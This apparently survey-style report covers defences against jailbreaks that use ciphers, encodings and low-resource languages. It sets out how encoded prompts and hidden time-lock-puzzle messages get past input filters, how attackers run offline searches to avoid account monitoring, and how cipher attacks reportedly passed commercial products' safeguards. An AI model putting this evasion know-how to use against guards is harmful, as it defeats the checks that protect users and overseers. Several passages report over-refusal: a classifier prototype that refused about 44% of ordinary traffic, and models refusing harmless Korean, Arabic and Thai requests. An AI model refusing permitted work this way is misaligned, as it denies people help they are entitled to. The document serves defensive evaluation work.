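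Ball and colleagues ran a larger test of input guards with 1,097 jailbreak prompts in plain and encoded form. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the plain prompts, 66% of those in ASCII codes and 88% of those with shifted letters. ShieldGemma, a 2-billion-parameter guard from Google, let through 79% of the plain prompts and between 78% and 92% of the encoded ones, so encoding made little difference to a guard that already missed most attacks. Prompts that passed a guard would not necessarily have produced harmful replies, and some of the encoded ones would presumably have confused the chat model too.

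A guard that lets an encoded message through may have been unable to decode it, or may have been able to decode it but failed to block it. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tries to separate these failures by asking a base model, in a separate task, to write out the decoded text. Because that text can match 90% of the original's characters and still lack the harmful part, the study also checks whether the important words are there. More examples of harmful requests may help a guard that can decode the message, but they are unlikely to help one that can't.

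### The filtering theorem

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some models, training better guards cannot close the gap, however good the training data. The theorem applies to input filters that have no access to the model's weights, and it rests on two assumptions and a construction.

One assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can unlock, but only by doing a long series of calculations one after another. Using many computers at once doesn't help. In the best-known version, the sender multiplies two large secret primes to get a number n and picks a starting number r. The solver squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, squares that, and so on, t times. The result is the key to the message:

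key = r^(2^t) mod n

If the primes are 7 and 11, then n is 77. With r = 2 and t = 10, the solver calculates 2, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the key is 16. The sender knows the primes and can skip most of this work. The sender multiplies 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, divides 2^10 (1,024) by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4, which is also 16.

Factoring 77 is easy, but no one knows a practical way to factor n when its primes are large enough. Cryptographers assume that solvers have no other shortcut. Decades of experience support this assumption, but no one has proved it.

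The theorem also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model. If the puzzle takes t steps, the result covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. For example, if ε were 1/2 and the model could carry out a million steps, the theorem would apply roughly to filters limited to far fewer than a thousand steps. It would not cover a filter half as fast as the model. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) state that the filter must be "substantially cheaper" than the model it guards.

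The construction starts with any chat model and any source of varied, harmless prompts. Writing a prompt involves many arbitrary choices, such as "shop" or "store", and a sender can use these choices to encode a hidden message. The message contains a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Ball and colleagues define an altered model that recovers the message from the choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. On almost all the harmless prompts, the altered model behaves exactly like the original.

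A fast filter cannot solve the puzzle in time, so it cannot distinguish the choices from random ones or the prompt from others from the same source. A filter that blocks such prompts must also block the harmless ones from that source. The attacker and the model need no shared secret.

Ball and colleagues also prove that even a filter more powerful than the model fails if the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one, provided the filter cannot break the encryption.

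### What the theorem implies for real guards

By the theorem, no external input filter that uses far less computation than the model can make every possible model safe. This matters most to a regulator or customer who cannot inspect a model and hopes to control it by putting a small filter in front of it. The result is a good reason to give auditors access to models' internals, as Ball and colleagues argue.

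The theorem shows that a model with the hidden behaviour could exist, but nobody has shown that ordinary chat models search a prompt's wording for puzzles. Ball and colleagues themselves call the behaviour "contrived", but they add that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, and give the example of a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that cost over 60 million dollars. That is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but the theorem doesn't help a developer estimate how many harmful requests a particular guard will miss. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) claims more than the theorem proves.

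The theorem also does not rule out a screen with the same resources as the model. A provider could have a second copy of the chat model decode and assess each message before the first copy answers. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with such a powerful filter could use it in place of the model, and would still have to make the filter safe. This objection is strong if the model comes from a stranger, but weaker for a developer who built both copies, since one copy can specialise in judging requests, which is a narrower job than answering them. The main obstacle for that developer is the cost of the second copy.

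The theorem also doesn't cover probes, because they use the model's internal activations. The proof shows that much weaker external filters fail for certain models. It doesn't show that every safe system needs equal resources, so it doesn't establish the conclusion Ball and colleagues draw in the 2026 version of their paper, that spending on safety "must match or exceed" spending on capability.

The theorem's prompts also differ from everyday encoded text, such as Base64 and Morse code, in looking completely ordinary. A guard that can't read such encoded text can still detect that it is encoded, and pass the message to a slower check or ask the user about it.

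### Filters on the output

Ball and colleagues proved a separate theorem about output filters, which check both the prompt and the reply. In this theorem, the filter may be more powerful than the model, but it cannot predict the consequences of the reply. The theorem represents those consequences by a measure of harm that may take far longer to calculate than either the model or the filter can run.

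By the theorem, for any model whose replies vary enough, there is an altered model whose replies are harmful by some measure, and no efficient filter can tell those replies from the original model's. The construction again hides a time-lock puzzle in arbitrary choices of wording, this time in the reply. The measure of harm depends on the puzzle's solution, which the filter would take too long to find.

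As a more natural example, Ball and colleagues imagine a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. A filter might not flag the plan, and the harm would appear only after the company carried it out.

They also point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the usual jailbreak, in which the model gives dangerous instructions in plain language and the filter can read whatever the user can. Llama Guard did well on GPT-4o's decoded text under these conditions. A reply in cipher is harder to screen because the user can decode it later with a program, with no time limit, but if the cipher is simple, the provider can run the same program.

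### Current products and the cost of a ban

The first theorem inspired an experiment. According to Quanta Magazine, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues replaced time-lock puzzles with a much simpler substitution cipher and got forbidden information from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The magazine attributes this to filters that were too weak to decode the prompts, while Ball and colleagues attribute it to a failure of the safety training inside the models. An outside tester sees only that the product answered, so they usually can't tell which layer should have stopped it.

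Newer products are still vulnerable to encoded prompts. In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* reported that the security company Adversa AI had found encoded prompts that got past both products' safeguards. In September, Rivasseau (2026) reported in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also vulnerable, although he expected Anthropic's Claude 5 models to be mostly unaffected.

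Refusing all encoded text would block many ordinary requests, even though much of this text is easy to recognise. Programmers paste Base64 from log files and emails to get help with a fault, security staff decode suspicious strings to find out what a program does, and students practise ciphers for homework. Historians and hobbyists now use chat models on old manuscripts. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, told the news agency AFP that people had cracked most of them with AI since mid-September 2026, The Straits Times reported.

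Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of a service's messages contain encoded text and that 20 in every million messages are encoded attacks. A ban on encoded text would block about 10,000 messages per million to stop those 20, or roughly 500 harmless messages for each attack. It would block 20 times the share of traffic that the classifiers built by Cunningham and colleagues flag, which is only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

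A ban on encoded text would also be incomplete. The perplexity filter that Maskey and colleagues tested stopped nearly all text with shifted letters, harmless or not, but missed Morse code. EvoJail's encodings would be harder to define because they leave ordinary English words in an unusual order. A guard strict enough to block them might also block messages from people learning English.

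## Defences against long-tail inputs and automated search

A provider that allows encoded text and rare languages needs a way to screen them. It can decode or translate each message before a guard checks it, train the chat model to refuse in more languages, or build guards with wider coverage. It can also monitor an account's activity over many messages, which matters most against an automated search.

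### Converting the message first

Input normalisation turns a message into a form that the guard can read. If the message is in another natural language, this means translating it into English. For encoded text, a program tries common decoders, such as those for Base64, Morse code and the 25 letter shifts, and keeps any result that looks like ordinary language. The guard then checks both the original and the converted text.

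The evidence for decoding or translating text before a guard checks it is mostly indirect. In tests by Maskey and colleagues, Llama Guard missed nearly all the harmful requests in cipher but stopped most of the harmful text once GPT-4o had decoded it. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on English conversations and on machine translations of them into ten African languages. The best guard on the translations, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, scored 85 out of 100 on them and 97 on the English versions. Translating the conversations back into English might recover some of those 12 points, depending on how many mistakes the translator made.

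Translators make the most mistakes in the languages where a guard depends most on translation. Abdullahi and colleagues also translated their conversations into Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia. Their automated quality check gave these translations an average of 0.38%, compared with over 92% for each of the other ten languages, and they left Tumbuka out. A single wrong word can also hide the harm. The Bengali version of MultiJail turned "hot-wire" into "warm", and a similar mistake in translating into English would give the guard a harmless question about warming a car.

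Decoders take very little compute, but a fixed list of them covers only known encodings, and EvoJail is designed to write new ones. Its prompts do contain the decoding rule, so a guard could try to apply it. The provider would then need either a guard that can follow unfamiliar code about as well as the chat model can, or a sandbox for running untrusted code.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity filters are cheap, but they can miss fluent attacks such as AutoDAN's and simple codes such as Morse. The people they block by mistake are a bigger concern. Suppose a filter's threshold blocks 1% of English messages and, because the scoring model has read little Zulu, 60% of Zulu ones. A service that receives a million English messages and 2,000 Zulu messages a day would block 10,000 and 1,200 of them. The overall rate of 1.1% looks tolerable, but the service would be nearly useless in Zulu. (These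 figures are invented.)

The provider could set a separate threshold for each language so that 1% of the messages in each are blocked. This would work for plain Zulu if the program could identify the language, but not for romanized Hindi or for sentences that mix two languages. Using high perplexity to trigger a closer check is safer than using it to block messages.

### Teaching the model to refuse in more languages

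Safety training can also transfer refusals from English to other languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that, unlike LASA, needs no example replies in any language.

The same model serves as both teacher and student. The student receives a harmful request in Bengali, for instance. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, receives the Bengali request, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. With this help, the teacher refuses more reliably. Training then adjusts the student so that its probabilities for each next token move closer to the teacher's, even though the student sees only the Bengali. The quantity that training reduces is:

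loss = (1/L) × Σ wₜ × KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities at token t)

L is the number of tokens in the reply. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The weight wₜ gives more influence to the tokens that determine whether the reply is a refusal. It is the teacher's certainty about the next token multiplied by the probability that the student gives to tokens other than the teacher's first choice.

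Suppose the teacher's certainty is 0.9 at the word "cannot", and the student gives that word a probability of 0.2. The weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. At a later word, where several phrasings would work, the teacher's certainty might be 0.4 and the student's probability for its first choice 0.5, so the weight is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The first word counts 3.6 times as much as the later one. Qin and colleagues then rescale the weights so that they average 1 over the reply.

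The reply can come from the student ("on-policy") or the teacher ("off-policy"). The researchers trained four models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested them in those languages and six others. The table gives attack success rates on MultiJail for two of the models. "Best rival" is the competing method with the lowest average rate over all ten languages.

| Model and training | Bengali (in training) | Swahili (not in training) | Javanese (not in training) | All ten languages |
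|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 14.0% | 69.5% | 39.4% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, best rival | 7.0% | 29.5% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, off-policy | 0.6% | 6.0% | 11.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, on-policy | 2.2% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 22.2% | 94.9% | 19.7% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, best rival | 10.8% | 72.4% | 22.9% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, off-policy | 4.8% | 63.8% | 17.5% | 9.9% |
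| Qwen3 8B, on-policy | 3.8% | 67.6% | 16.8% | 10.0% |

Llama's results in Swahili and Javanese are the best evidence that the training carries over to new languages. Qwen's attack success rate in Swahili stayed high after training mainly because Qin and colleagues count invalid replies, such as nonsense, as successful attacks. Of the 63.8% in the off-policy row, 57.1 points were invalid replies and only 6.7 points were unsafe ones. The original model's 94.9% was probably mostly nonsense too, so these figures don't show how much harmful Swahili text the training prevented.

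The English request and the instruction both seem to help the teacher. On Llama, the average attack success rate was 7.0% with only the request, 8.0% with only the instruction and 2.0% with both. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal instead left the rate at 11.6% and cut the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.2 to 18.6. The full method left that score unchanged. But tests of knowledge and mathematics don't measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless questions, the most likely side effect of training on harmful ones.

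The method is cheap because nobody has to write or buy replies. Qin and colleagues estimate that the rival training methods needed $450 to $1,200 worth of GPT-4o text. Their own method still needed accurate translations of the requests and a model that already refused well in English. Zhang and colleagues found Grok less safe in English than in Bengali, so it would make a poor teacher unless the method used a source language other than English.

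A developer could try the same method on encodings by giving the student an encoded request and the teacher the plain one. Qin and colleagues tested only natural languages, however, and the method may not work on encodings. When Anthropic researchers fine-tuned a model on successful attacks, the protection did not reliably carry over, for instance from ordinary text to code. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, give this as one reason they turned to separate classifiers.

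### Guards for many languages

Researchers usually rate guards by F1, which combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. F1, their harmonic mean, depends heavily on the share of harmful texts in the test set. If half the texts are harmful, a guard that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 67. If all the texts are harmful, the same guard has an F1 of 100.

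In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) built a guard with only about half a billion parameters that covers 100 languages. They grouped the languages by how similarly an existing multilingual model represented them, then trained on one or two well-resourced languages from each group, 13 in total. On 11 low-resource languages outside the training set, including Hausa, Pashto and Javanese, the larger version's average F1 was between 82.6 and 86.3, compared with 86.3 in English.

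That is impressive coverage for such a small model, but some of the test sets contain only harmful requests, which raises the average. JailbreakBench is a harder test because it also has harmless requests on the same topics. There CREST scored 78 in English, 71 in Hausa and 69 in Thai. The Hausa and Thai scores are barely better than flagging every request would get on an evenly divided set. Bansal and Mishra, of the security company Repello AI, also used machine translation for both training and testing, so the guard may do worse on messages that people write themselves.

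UbuntuGuard's test conversations are based on questions written by 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders. A language model wrote a safety policy for each question, and other models wrote one conversation that followed the policy and one that broke it. The table shows F1 scores for five guards.

| Guard | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Everything in an African language |
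|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |

The first three guards apply fixed categories of harm rather than the policy, which may explain why they did badly even in English. The fall from left to right better shows the effect of language. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did better with the policy in English, and the larger one did much better, so a provider should probably not translate its rules along with the conversation. With everything translated, the tested models' average error rate was 24% in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja.

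Training a guard on more languages can backfire. If most of the Zulu examples are attacks, for instance, the guard may learn to treat Zulu itself as a warning sign. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware, describes a guard trained on both safe and unsafe examples in each of 46 languages. Its developers also paired each type of harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in similar words. On seven standard benchmarks, the smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones on average. Benchmarks contain many borderline prompts, so it would flag a smaller share of harmless prompts in ordinary traffic. Like any input guard, it does not check replies, so if it cannot read an encoded message, it cannot catch the attack from the decoded reply.

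Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, are among the few who have tested multilingual guards against automated search. They wrote requests in 13 language settings, mostly well resourced, that broke rules in regional AI regulations. They gave some of the requests endings optimised with PAIR and AutoDAN to get past guards. Nine of the 11 existing guards they tested caught fewer than 20% of the requests with these endings.

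The search contributed little to that result. Zhao and colleagues had already reworded the requests as professional or official enquiries, and most of the guards missed nearly all of them before the search added anything. Llama Guard 4 caught 16% of the reworded requests and 19% once the search had added optimised endings. Many of the rules may also fall outside the categories these guards learned. The researchers' own 7-billion-parameter guard caught 92% of the requests with optimised endings, but they had trained it on similar data and supplied the relevant rule with each request.

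The scores also vary between papers. On a set of harmful requests that mix several languages, Bansal and Mishra reported scores of 91 for PolyGuard and 77 for Llama Guard 3, while Zhao and colleagues reported 81 and 61. A buyer would do better to test the candidates on a sample of its own traffic.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's guards cover fewer subjects but have faced far more determined attackers. Sharma and colleagues first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the guards should block and allow. On chemical weapons, for example, the guards should block help with obtaining restricted chemicals but allow explanations of school chemistry. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and replies for every item. The researchers then varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and trained an input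 classifier and an output classifier on the results.

The output classifier scores the reply after every token and stops it as soon as the score passes a threshold, so users can still read replies as the model writes them. If the constitution changes, the developers can generate new training data without collecting examples by hand.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten of their questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. No jailbreak in the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai,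 Anthropic's consumer site, which made it unusable as a product.

A later version, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless topics, raised refusals on Claude.ai by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of types held out of the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. No human attackers targeted this version in the study, so the 95% figure covers only a fixed set of attacks and may not hold against people who adapt.

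### Judging the reply together with the request

Cunningham and colleagues later found weaknesses in that design, which led them to the exchange classifier. They then reduced the computation it needed in two steps. They first used a cascade, in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% to a larger one. In the final system, a probe on the chat model's activations does the first check and passes on about 5.5%.

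Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. To stop one odd word from triggering an alarm, they average the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training and use a similar running average after training.

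When the probe passes an exchange on, the final score combines both opinions:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In tests on recorded attacks, combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone, partly because they tended to make different mistakes. Pairing two separate classifiers helped less because they agreed more closely.

Participants in a bounty programme attacked each system. The table shows the number of "high-risk" attacks, meaning those that got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

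| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Added compute, relative to the first row | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk attacks on average. If successes were independent, a system that was no better would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the rewards and four of the questions partway through.

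Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They found none for the two-stage system either, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Human testers' failure to find a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about what a search program could find.

The attacks that got past the defences often made the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on hard science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who has to scramble both the request and the reply may therefore get much worse answers, though the difference between the two attacks suggests that a search might find methods that reduce accuracy less.

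### Do these classifiers cover translated and encoded text?

Both papers deal with encoded text more directly than with translation. Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a coded conversation, as CipherChat does, or to get a reply that makes no sense without the question. Some participants who attacked the prototype tried encodings, but the most successful reports relied mainly on innocent-sounding paraphrases and very long replies.

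The automated tests included ciphers and translations. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions, but this doesn't rule out one that worked on nine. The 95% figure pools every kind of attack, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers would do on Swahili or Morse code alone.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that a guard can interpret many disguised replies, such as those in Base64, without seeing the question. They also found that requests scattered in pieces often become easier to detect once the model starts to reassemble them, because the result resembles the ciphers that the classifier was trained to block. They report no test on translated requests.

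In principle, a probe can handle both low-resource languages and encoded text without its own decoder, because it reads the activations of the model that has to understand the message. But Balani and Panda found that probes trained on English had trouble separating harmful requests from similar harmless ones in Swahili and Amharic. Training on translated examples may fix this, but a developer would have to test it in each language. These classifiers also cover only a few catastrophic subjects, so they would not catch most of the requests in MultiJail or EvoJail's tests.

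### Watching the account

A guard that checks one conversation at a time can miss the pattern that an automated search leaves across many. EvoJail sends about 2,100 messages for each target, all made from only ten underlying requests. A provider can look for accounts that trigger the guards unusually often or that keep sending versions of the same request.

The bounty programmes provide weak evidence that the first signal works. When counting genuine attempts, Cunningham and colleagues included only accounts for which the classifiers had refused more than 5% of messages, because they assumed the other participants were using their free access for something else. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic is 0.05%, a hundredth of that threshold.

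Suppose a provider reviews any account with three refusals in 200 messages. At the ordinary refusal rate, an innocent user would average 0.1 refusals, and if refusals fell at random, about 155 innocent users in a million would reach three. An attacker with a 5% refusal rate would average ten. In practice, refusals don't fall at random, because a chemist, or a Hausa speaker whose language the guard handles badly, may trigger it every day. A person should therefore look at the messages before the provider closes an account.

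Repeated requests are harder to match when each copy is encoded differently, but comparing the decoded text would help. Many of EvoJail's encodings only rearrange words, so even comparing which words appear might be enough to match the copies. The provider would have to store messages and compare them across accounts, which would reduce users' privacy somewhat.

A limit on the number of messages would slow a search but might not stop it. At 100 messages a day, EvoJail's search would take three weeks from one account, or one day from 21 accounts. Many businesses send far more than that through a single account, so a limit low enough to matter would have to apply mainly to new or suspicious accounts. The provider can also withhold information that would help the search select near misses over hopeless attempts, such as whether a guard or the model itself refused.

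### Retraining on what a search finds

When monitoring or their own search reveals a new encoding, developers can add it to the training data. For a constitution-based classifier, this means applying the encoding to the existing examples, including harmless ones, and retraining. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally improved with more kinds of transformation in the training data. They also warn that poor examples can make a classifier worse, so developers should first check that each new attack draws harmful replies from an unguarded model.

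Developers have to keep retraining a model for as long as people attack it. After Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on their own attacks, a new search still filled 39% of its archive with working prompts. Developers should repeat the search after each round of retraining and keep the old attacks as a regression test, because a new version can lose protection that an earlier one had.

### The attacker who searches offline

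Account monitoring can't detect a search that an attacker runs on private hardware with a downloaded open model, because no provider sees the 2,100 messages. Two of EvoJail's three targets were open models. The attacker can then use only the finished encodings on a commercial product. Trying 16 of them on three requests each would take 48 messages, which might not stand out.

How well this works depends on whether the encodings transfer between models. The evidence on fixed encodings is mixed, since FlipAttack's simplest version worked far better on GPT-4 Turbo than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. An attacker would probably have to adapt the encodings to the new target, and each adjustment requires sending more messages that the provider can see.

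A guard that attackers cannot download makes offline search less useful. A search against Llama 3 doesn't show how Anthropic's classifiers will respond, so the attacker has to test prompts on the live product. Participants in the last bounty programme made about 198,000 such attempts and found one high-risk attack, and they had permission to keep trying. Open guards such as HaloGuard and Llama Guard lack this advantage because the attacker can include them in the offline search. A provider could fine-tune an open guard on its own data and keep the new version secret, but attacks that beat the public version may still work against it.

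None of this protects an open model itself. Whoever runs it can leave out the guards, and can also fine-tune away its refusals.

### A layered design

A provider could combine these defences as follows.

| Layer | Purpose | What is likely to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoders and language identification | Give the guards readable text, and mark messages they may misread | New encodings, poor translations |
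| Safety training in many languages | Refuse harms of every kind, including those outside the guards' subjects | Languages and encodings far from the training data |
| Probe on every exchange | Find suspicious exchanges at almost no cost | Requests whose harm the model itself doesn't represent clearly |
| Exchange classifier on suspicious traffic | Make the decision to block, with the request and reply side by side | Replies that look harmless even in context |
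| Account monitoring | Make searches on the live product slow and risky | Searches on open models, attacks spread over many accounts |
| The developer's own search and retraining | Find and repair weaknesses in the other layers | Encodings that the search never tries |

The first layer should send messages in unfamiliar languages or with high perplexity to the larger exchange classifier, and should not block anything itself. The classifier can then let them through, so no user loses a reply just for writing in Zulu. The probe in Anthropic's final system already sends 5.5% of traffic to this classifier. If rare languages and encoded text added another 1% of all traffic, the classifier's workload would grow by about 18%.

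Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer adds, using a sample of prompts from their bounty programme. About 14% succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2% after they added the input classifier and 0.5% with the output classifier as well. The gain depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, one attack in a thousand gets past all of them. But if all three miss the same 10% because none can decode a particular encoding, the second and third add nothing. A provider that already has an English-trained input guard would therefore gain more from a probe or an output check than from a second guard with the same training.

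## Measuring robustness to long-tail inputs

A provider that builds such layers needs to know whether they work in Hausa or Morse code as well as in plain English. This is harder to measure than robustness in English because the model, the translator and the judge can all make mistakes that can look like safety or a jailbreak.

### Four kinds of reply

A model may respond to a harmful request by giving harmful help or by refusing, which here includes offering safe advice instead. It may also misunderstand the request and answer a different one, or write fluent text that agrees to help but contains nothing useful, like the five-step plans among EvoJail's sample replies.

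Suppose a tester sends the same 100 harmful requests in English and in a language the model handles badly. The figures are invented.

| Reply | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal or safe advice | 85 | 40 |
| Misunderstanding | 2 | 30 |
| Fluent but useless | 3 | 20 |

Counting only harmful help gives a rate of 10% in both languages. Counting everything except refusals gives 15% in English and 60% in the other language. Among the requests the model understood, it failed to refuse 13 of 98 in English (13%) and 30 of 70 in the other language (43%). The harmful-help rate describes the danger today. The rate among understood requests, as with GPT-4's replies in Hmong, is a better guide to what may happen once the model learns the language. A tester who records all four counts can calculate any of these rates.

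In the government exercise on ten languages, Vij and colleagues labelled each reply for whether it was safe and relevant, and separately for whether it was a refusal. During labelling, they added a "not applicable" label for replies that fitted neither scheme, and they recommend separate labels for gibberish, off-topic text and mixed languages. One question, in Telugu, was whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's parent. The reply rambled about a film star, then switched to English and discussed where the actress Reese Witherspoon lives.

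Refusals can also be hard to recognise. The annotators noticed that replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which would be impolite. Some Cantonese replies only described lawful alternatives. A judge that searches for translated refusal phrases would count these as jailbreaks.

To separate useful harmful help from empty text, a judge needs to know what harmful content would look like for each request. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, wrote between one and seven yes-or-no questions for each of 1,235 security-related requests in English and Korean. Each question has a weight from 1 to 3, according to how dangerous the content would be. A refusal scores zero, and any other reply scores:

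risk = 100 × (sum of the weights of questions answered "yes") / (sum of all the weights)

If a request has three questions with weights 1, 2 and 3, and the reply contains the content described in the first two, the reply scores 100 × 3/6 = 50. Ten fully harmful replies in a hundred and a hundred slightly harmful ones can both average 10, so testers should also publish the spread of scores.

### How judges err outside English

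Vij and colleagues found that people disagreed with the model judge on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay, they disagreed on 5% or less. These rates don't follow the amount of text available in each language, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili. Some of the differences may come from the test itself. Jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language whose test set included them, and the Cantonese set had none. Several national teams also labelled the replies, each covering one to three languages, and some may have been stricter than others.

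The most common cause of disagreement between the judge and the human annotator was a reply that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model explained what the sample would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the reply because of the warning, while the annotator thought its tone and detail encouraged the plan. The Cantonese team found that the judge also accepted encouragement of wrongdoing if the reply gave no detailed steps.

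A disagreement rate doesn't show whether the judge misses harmful replies or flags harmless ones. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 20% of requests in both English and Swahili. The judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies in each language, but detects 90% of the harmful ones in English and only 60% in Swahili. The judge will then report a harmful reply rate of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22% in English and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 16% in Swahili, so the model looks safer in Swahili even though the true rates are equal.

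If native speakers label a random sample of replies, the tester can estimate both error rates and correct the result:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For Swahili, this gives (0.16 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05) = 20%. The correction is accurate only if the labels are, and annotators in the government exercise sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. At least two people should therefore label each reply without seeing each other's answers. Lee and colleagues had two annotators, who agreed on 94% of the individual questions.

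They used these labels to compare 24 model judges and all 2,024 possible panels of three. The best panel for the original English requests had an F1 of 0.882, which fell to 0.754 on Korean requests set in Korea. Part of that fall may reflect an inflated English score, because they used the same labels to select the panel and to score it. For the study, they chose a different panel, which had an F1 of at least 0.783 on every version of the requests. The most accurate single judge, Claude Opus 4.5, covered only 77.4% of the material because it refused to grade many replies. If judges refuse to grade the most harmful replies, leaving those replies out would make the tested model look safer.

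Back-translation is an easy way to choose which replies a native speaker should read. The tester translates each reply into English and has the judge assess both versions. If the verdicts differ, either the judge misjudged the original or the translation changed its meaning, and a person can determine which. This method will miss replies that the judge misjudges in both languages, such as those that begin with a warning, so native speakers should also read some replies with matching verdicts.

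Harmless control requests show whether models also refuse requests they should answer. Lee and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one that used similar keywords, and found that models refused up to about twice as many of the harmless ones in Korean as in English. Some of the apparent safety in Korean was therefore general caution. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had lower, and therefore better, vulnerability scores in Arabic (7.0) and Thai (5.9) than in English (14.0), but it was also oversensitive to harmless text in Arabic and Thai.

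Testers can use harmless questions as controls. For encoded text, they can ask which day follows Tuesday, in the same encoding as the harmful requests. If the model can't answer that, its failure to answer the harmful requests is not evidence that it has learned to refuse them. Controls can also test the judge, since a "harmful" verdict on a correct answer to a harmless question is a false alarm.

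### What ten requests can show

Each of EvoJail's searches scored its candidates on ten requests. Suppose an attack succeeds on seven out of ten. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 10, the interval runs from 40% to 89%, so ten requests are too few to tell whether the attack works on most such requests.

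| Successes | Requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 70 | 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 700 | 1,000 | 67% to 73% |
| 0 | 50 | 0% to 7% |

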